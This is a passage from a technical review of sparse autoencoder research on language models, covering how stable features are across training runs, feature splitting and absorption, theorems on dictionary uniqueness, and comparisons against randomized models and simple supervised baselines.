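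Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more extreme case. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the activations lay along a single direction, because a few entries were enormous for some tokens. Call that direction v, and let u be any direction at right angles to it. An SAE could represent v with one feature, or it could use two:

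(0.8v + 0.6u) + (0.8v − 0.6u) = 1.6v

The u parts cancel, so any u works, and different runs can learn different ones. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it does little to discourage the pair. An L1 penalty does, because the pair has a total strength of 2, compared with 1.6 for the single feature. This helps explain why Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK SAEs.

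Removing one feature of such a pair leaves an unwanted 0.6u behind, which can badly disrupt the language model, so these arbitrary features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In five models, only 5% to 11% of the top 50 features recurred in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all features. Adding an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or error.

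Gerasimov's group found that stable features contributed far more to reconstruction and prediction than unstable ones. Delisle and Tan's result seems to contradict this, but it concerns only the top-ranked features. Across the full set, they too found that more important features tended to be slightly more stable.

Their main remedy, which resembles what Mu and Viswanath did for word embeddings, was to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred. But the share for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so the dominant direction explains only a small part of the overall disagreement.

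The encoder may explain some of the rest. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a separate search for the best coefficients for each activation, as in classical sparse coding. They tested this on two small language models and two image models. Matched directions from different runs had an average cosine of 0.84, 18% higher than the average for six SAE designs but only 2% higher than the best one. The features' strengths on each input improved more, with a correlation between runs 13% higher than with the best SAE. So the encoder seems to matter more for deciding which features are active than for finding their directions.

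High agreement between runs can also be misleading. Choi's method includes a penalty for similar features. Without it, about a quarter of the directions the method learned for Pythia 160M were duplicates, but agreement was slightly higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.81 for the full method.

### Atoms made of other atoms

Even if every run gave the same dictionary, its directions might not be the most basic ones. Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding a second time, to the atoms, and obtained about 200 broader directions that they called meta-atoms. The biochemistry atom was roughly a sum of biology and chemistry. A meta-atom they labelled food contributed to the atoms for desserts, drinks, spices and grilling. The racing and sports meta-atoms both contributed to the atom for bicycle racing.

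The researchers presented this as a hierarchy of topics. Leask and colleagues later did much the same with SAEs but drew a more sceptical conclusion. According to Paulo and Belrose, Leask's team used a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, to split the features of an ordinary SAE into further features. The team argued that SAE features are therefore not canonical units, which would have to be unique, complete and indivisible.

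The biochemistry example shows why this conclusion doesn't make the original atom a mistake. Many words, such as *cytosol* and *mitochondria*, belong specifically to biochemistry, so a separate biochemistry atom can allow each to be represented with one fewer coefficient. With only 200 directions, it makes more sense to combine the atoms for biology and chemistry. Kilgarriff argued that lexicographers divide a word's uses differently for different readers, and the size of a dictionary of directions similarly affects how meanings are divided.

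Some features do need splitting. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one feature was active for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which share little except part of a word. A dictionary of 131,072 features had separate features for them.

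### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues had already seen features split in this way as they enlarged their dictionaries. Splitting is harmless if the general feature remains intact alongside the specific ones, but absorption often prevents this. For example, a feature for snakes can stop the feature for words starting with S from responding to *snake*.

Sparsity encourages absorption, just as it encourages combined features for a word in a context. If the snake feature points along the sum of an S direction and a snake direction, the SAE can reconstruct the activation for *snake* with one active feature instead of two and the same error. The S feature can still be active on all the other S words, but it is no longer active on *snake*, so its label is not quite accurate.

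Peng and colleagues followed this process with features for the letter *a*. The table gives the percentage of examples with each two-letter beginning on which a feature was active:

| Dictionary size | Feature | *ah-* | *ab-* | *ap-* | *as-* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | *a-* | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | *a-* | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 2,048 | *ab-* | 0 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,048 | *ap-* | 0 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
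| 2,048 | *as-* | 3 | 0 | 0 | 78 |

The larger dictionary had no separate feature for *ah-*, so the general *a-* feature still covered it completely. But the general feature had mostly stopped responding to the three beginnings that had their own features. Each of those three features also pointed partly in the direction of the general one, as the explanation above predicts.

In still larger dictionaries, the general feature came back. Peng's group had allowed 32 active features in the smaller dictionaries and 128 in the largest ones. When they allowed 128 at every size, the general feature no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes, so the limit of 32 was probably the main cause. But allowing more active features made runs agree less in the experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, so the setting that best preserves general features may not give the most repeatable dictionary.

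Training a Matryoshka SAE requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activations on its own, then a larger part that includes it, and so on. The early features can't rely on later, more specific ones, which encourages them to stay general. But this doesn't make the dictionaries from different runs match. When Choi and colleagues grouped similar features for an image model into clusters, the cluster sizes had a rank correlation of only 0.22 between Matryoshka runs, compared with 0.95 for their own method.

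### When is a dictionary unique?

Mathematicians have found conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applied one of these results to SAEs. The result requires the spark condition, which is that no two different combinations of at most k directions add up to the same vector. If this condition holds, if every vector is an exact sum of k directions, and if the data contain enough different combinations, then any two dictionaries that fit are the same apart from the order and scale of their directions.

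Two combinations can involve 2k directions between them, so the condition requires any 2k directions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. So k can be at most half the number of dimensions. Five atoms in 300 dimensions are well within this limit. Activations in Pythia 70M have 512 dimensions, so k = 256 is exactly at the limit, which may partly explain why almost no features recurred there. Training also had another problem, since only 21% of the features were active often enough for Lim and colleagues to analyse.

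The theorem also specifies a number of examples that is enough to guarantee uniqueness, for a dictionary of m directions:

n = k × C(m, k)²

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions out of m. For Arora's dictionary, n is about 3.5 × 10²⁹, but the researchers had about 60,000 word vectors. For Gerasimov's SAEs, n is about 10³⁶³. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary for either kind of vector.

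Song's group found that fewer vectors can be enough. They generated 50,000 vectors from 16 known directions, with three active at a time, although the formula gives about 940,000. The directions that TopK SAEs learned had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. On a real language model, TopK SAEs from different runs had an average cosine of 0.80 with each other. That is compatible with the lower percentages above, because the average can be this high even when many features match poorly. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would count as shared.

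On real models, however, the ranking of the two designs is reversed. On GPT-2, with about the same number of active features, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable with an L1 penalty and 52% with TopK. The L1 version rebuilt the activations less accurately, accounting for 83% of their variance, compared with 89% for TopK. In the artificial test, Song's group gave TopK the true number of directions and the true k. Nobody knows either number for a language model, or whether its activations are exact sums of a few directions.

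Peng and colleagues proved a result that doesn't fix those numbers in advance. If each vector is an exact sum of at most K directions from a well-behaved set, and the data contain every combination in enough variety, then no other dictionary can rebuild all the vectors with a limit below K directions per vector. Any dictionary with fewer directions than the original set needs at least 2K of them for some vectors. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for both. To describe a tree alone, they would need a second word meaning "without the pavement". Having one word for the tree and another for the pavement also takes only two words, and is more useful.

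They also proved that, under further assumptions about the data, a dictionary that is too small should still recover the most common true directions. If those assumptions hold, many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the features in their 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. This is the best evidence so far against the view that enlarging a dictionary just replaces its features with narrower ones. The theory doesn't predict what percentage should persist, so this isn't a strict test of it. The vectors also came from text-embedding models, so the result may not apply to activations inside a language model that generates text.

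Peng's group then trained SAEs on different collections of text, a harder test than changing the seed, and between 26% and 59% of the features matched. At most 15% matched for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. On a fixed set of vectors, PCA gives essentially the same directions every time, yet people generally find them hard to interpret. Agreement between runs on the same data is therefore not enough to show that a direction means anything. Arora's atom for the surnames of people called Albert could also recur in every run if the pattern is strong enough in Wikipedia.

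### Keeping the features that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs and removed near-duplicates, much as Arora's group had merged their atoms. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features.

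*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on interpreting language models, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds along with reconstruction error, but notes that training several SAEs takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run instead. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, this measure ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, and combining it with five other measures raised the figure to 87%.

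The researchers had expected the opposite: isolated directions would be easier to find again, and crowded ones harder to tell apart. They checked whether crowded features matched more often only because they had more neighbours to match by accident, and found that the matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90. Important topics may have many related features in every run, while isolated directions more often result from the random start.

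## Do feature dictionaries beat random and simple baselines?

Dubossarsky's group found that sense vectors built from shuffled labels could score as well on similarity tests as those built from the original labels. Researchers can check sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a similar way, by randomizing the language model or the dictionary's directions. If a score stays high after this change, it is poor evidence that the dictionary found what the model learned. On several widely used tests, the randomized versions score close to the real ones. Simple supervised methods usually beat SAEs when researchers already know which concept they want.

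### How a language model grades a feature

A dictionary can have millions of features, too many for people to read. Researchers therefore often have one language model describe each feature and another test the description, a method that OpenAI developed for neurons. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a forum report from 2023, applied it to sparse dictionaries as follows:

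1. Run the model under study on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and record the feature's strength on every token.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest average strength and show five of them to GPT-4, along with the strengths.
3. Have GPT-4 write a short explanation, such as "the feature activates on legal terminology".
4. Give GPT-3.5 only the explanation, and have it predict the feature's strength on every token of ten other fragments, five with high strengths and five chosen at random.
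5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

One feature was active on the symbols for pounds, euros and dollars. GPT-4 described it as the dollar sign, and that explanation scored 0.38. A broader explanation would probably have scored higher, so the score depends on the explainer as well as the feature.

In an MLP layer of the small model Pythia 70M, SAE features had a higher average score than neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. SAE features still scored higher without their learned threshold, which removes weak activity and might make any direction look cleaner. Adding a threshold to random directions made no noticeable difference.

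For a layer's full activation, SAE features scored no higher than single entries of the vector when the report scored all ten fragments together, but they did better when it scored the high-strength and random fragments separately. Some entries stay high throughout a fragment full of numbers. The explanation "numbers" then predicts which fragments have high values, so it can correlate well across all ten even if it can't predict any differences between tokens within a fragment. The follow-up paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), also concluded that SAE features were easier to explain than the alternatives.

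Later studies often use yes-or-no tests, which need less compute. In detection, the judge reads the explanation and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

Detection tests are usually easy because they compare passages that activate a feature with random ones. Suppose a feature responds to *tie* only when it means a drawn match, but the explanation is "the word *tie*". Random passages would rarely use *tie* to mean the clothing, so this overly broad explanation could get a perfect score.

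### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: one with every weight replaced by random numbers of a similar size, one that kept only the trained token vectors, and one from before training. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

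The control scored close to chance on fuzzing. But the random models' scores overlapped with the trained model's, especially in larger models. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model, so model size may matter.

The examples suggest why the random models did so well. One feature in an untrained model responded to *trainers*, and its top examples included tennis coaches, medical training equipment and Asics shoes. In another random model, a feature responded to *Christian* in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Andersen". A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a direction for it. Such features are easy to explain, but they don't separate a word's different meanings.

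Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still easy to explain. The average interpretation score did not show this difference between the dictionaries.

Other measures distinguish trained from random networks more clearly. Gerasimov and colleagues also found high detection scores for a random GPT-2, but the SAE's features did not recur when they trained it again. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared SAEs for the small model SmolLM2 and a random copy. It distinguished the two in all ten layers tested by measuring how unevenly the learned directions share the available dimensions.

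Chess provides a test with known answers, because the moves determine where every piece is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on models trained on records of chess games. The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how well single features identified properties of the board. The best SAEs scored 0.48 on the trained model and 0.11 on a random one. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read each property from the activations, scored 0.98. The SAEs had therefore found real information about the board but missed much of what the probes could read.

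### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In the first control, they fixed the feature directions, which are in the SAE's decoder, at random values. In the second, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values. In each control, they trained the rest of the SAE as usual.

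The table gives results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features per token. The probing columns show how accurately a classifier could identify concepts, such as a text's language, from one or five features, where guessing would give 50%. The editing test transfers feature values from one word to another, for example from *Tokyo* to *Paris*. A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

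| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 85% | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 79% | 66% | 72% | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 69% | 80% | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 64% | 73% | 0.64 |

On automated interpretation, the SAE whose directions stayed near their random start scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that their controls match trained SAEs on standard tests, but they relied on the best control for each test. Fixed random directions were the best control for one-feature probing, and directions near their random start were the best for editing. No single control matched the trained SAE on every test. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons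 and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

The controls are also less random than they sound. In two of them the encoder is still trained, and both probing and automated interpretation depend on when a feature is active, not on its decoder direction. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The random encoder is the strictest control for interpretation, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

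Even so, the results show that high scores don't require accurate directions. This matters because researchers often treat a feature's direction as their discovery. Some tests are harder to pass with random directions. In one by Makelov and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. SAEs with random directions were much worse than trained ones at changing the model's answer by editing a few features.

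Trained SAEs also did clearly better in two other studies. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used features to match corresponding items, such as mathematical statements or terms in different languages. It compared an SAE with a random dictionary matched for number of features, sparsity and extra weight on rare features. The SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons. The random dictionary did worse than ordinary activations on every task, so sparsity and weighting rare features more heavily can't alone explain the SAE's success.

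*SAE-Audit* (2026) tested features on passages written to fit their names. Neurons and random directions can pass this test by being active on almost any text. When the paper swapped the names, so that each feature was tested on passages written for a different one, neurons and random directions still scored 36% to 66%. SAE features scored 2% to 4%, as they should if they respond to something specific.

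### Would the tests recognize a perfect dictionary?

SAEs can also reconstruct artificial data well without finding most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues made vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

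*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used artificial data to check SAE benchmarks. The data came from 16,384 known features, some of which could be active only when a broader one was. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each and also built a perfect dictionary of the 4,096 most common true features. One popular test measures whether removing features can correct a biased classifier, such as one that has learned to associate doctors with men. The perfect dictionary scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On real activations, scores on this test and a related one sometimes fell as an SAE trained longer.

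Probing was more reliable, but on the artificial data its accuracy neared the maximum too early to distinguish between SAEs. With 16 features, nearly every SAE identified individual true features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

A randomized SAE can score higher than a trained one. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the features that affected a model's output. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one raised the count from 328 to 3,040, because the random encoder activated nearly every feature. A higher count therefore doesn't mean the dictionary is better.

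### Simple methods when the concept is known

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs help to train probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, the SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained on the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

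The researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each task, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus SAE probes, and measured accuracy on separate test data. This avoids giving SAEs an advantage just because there are many versions to try. With plenty of training data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

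A few meaningful features might be more useful when the data are poor. The researchers therefore tried as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of each answer, and wrong labels. They also changed the test data, for instance by translating the sentences given to a probe trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English. SAE probes did better on some tasks, but on average they gave no improvement in any of these conditions.

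SAE probes had looked better than the baseline in earlier work that combined features from every token in a passage. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, reports that this advantage shrank when Kantamneni's group let the baseline use every token too. The survey adds that studies differ in many other ways, so this change can't explain all their disagreements.

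Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detecting concepts and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. One of the simplest methods, difference-in-means, takes labelled examples and calculates

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

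The dot product of w with an activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of w steers the model. This is much like averaging the offsets of many analogy pairs.

The detection test included difficult passages in which a related ambiguous word had a different meaning. For a concept about drawn matches, such a passage might mention a *tie* worn with a shirt. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the final score zero.

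Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. Prompting (asking the model to include the concept) was best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive on either task. However, the detection test mixed the ambiguous words with easier passages, so the overall ranking doesn't show how well SAEs separate meanings.

The methods also had different information in this comparison. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE features, so the SAE depended on those labels being accurate, whereas the supervised methods could learn from 144 examples of each concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that SAEs could steer nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, when the features were chosen and labelled using supervision. The dictionaries seem to contain useful directions that the original labels didn't identify, but needing labelled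 examples to find them removes one of the main advantages of an SAE.

### Can SAEs be defended?

One defence is that random networks preserve the structure of their input. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the coefficients z. An SAE trained on a random network might therefore be correctly finding structure that was already in the text.

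Heap and colleagues suggested this themselves and found some support for it. They trained SAEs on GloVe word vectors, which were somewhat easier to represent sparsely than random vectors with the same mean and spread. Passing either kind of vector through a small random network made it easier still, so the network may also create some sparse structure. This is a plausible explanation for the high scores, but they still aren't evidence of what a model has learned, because the text alone can produce them.

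It is also possible that the problem lies with older SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that a Matryoshka design led on five of eight measures in SAEBench, a standard set of tests. But Chanin found that only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish four similar Matryoshka SAEs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. TopK did best on Korznikov's artificial data, but on real activations its randomized versions were again competitive. Some designs are probably better, but a higher score doesn't establish this unless randomized versions score low on the same test.

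The most convincing argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas someone has to name a concept before training a probe for it. Most of the comparisons above start from known concepts, so they hardly test this advantage. Arseniev-Koehler's group used atoms to find topics missing from a database of violent deaths. Kantamneni and colleagues cite studies in which SAEs helped to find bias in classifiers and undesirable features in a model trained on human preferences. But when they used SAEs to look for faulty labels and misleading patterns in their own datasets, simple methods could find similar problems. The chess experiment also suggests that a dictionary can miss much of what a model represents. SAEs are therefore a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but the lack of a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

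### Controls from research on word embeddings

Research on word embeddings already had versions of many of these controls. SAE studies have adopted some more fully than others:

- Planted ground truth, such as pseudowords: SAE researchers now do something similar with artificial vectors, and board games provide known answers for trained models. A closer equivalent would be to merge two words throughout a language model's training text and check whether an SAE separates them, but none of these tests does so.
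- Random assignment, such as shuffled sense labels: SAE studies increasingly use random networks, random directions or swapped names, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) includes SAEs with random directions as a control for image models. Korznikov's group recommends testing every new design against all three of their controls, which is not yet routine.
- Frequency-only baselines, such as the one Yaghoobzadeh's group used for ambiguous words: SAE studies rarely have an exact equivalent. The random dictionary in the matching study comes close, since it had the same sparsity and rarity weighting as the SAE. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) calculates the interpretation score of a rule that is active on random tokens at a fixed rate, but it studies a model's weights, not SAE features.
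- Human tests with distractors, such as word intrusion and the police lineup: SAE studies mostly use language models as judges and random passages as distractors. AxBench has harder distractors based on other meanings of a word, but a language model wrote them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* used human labels for images, and its measures based on matching features to those labels clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones.
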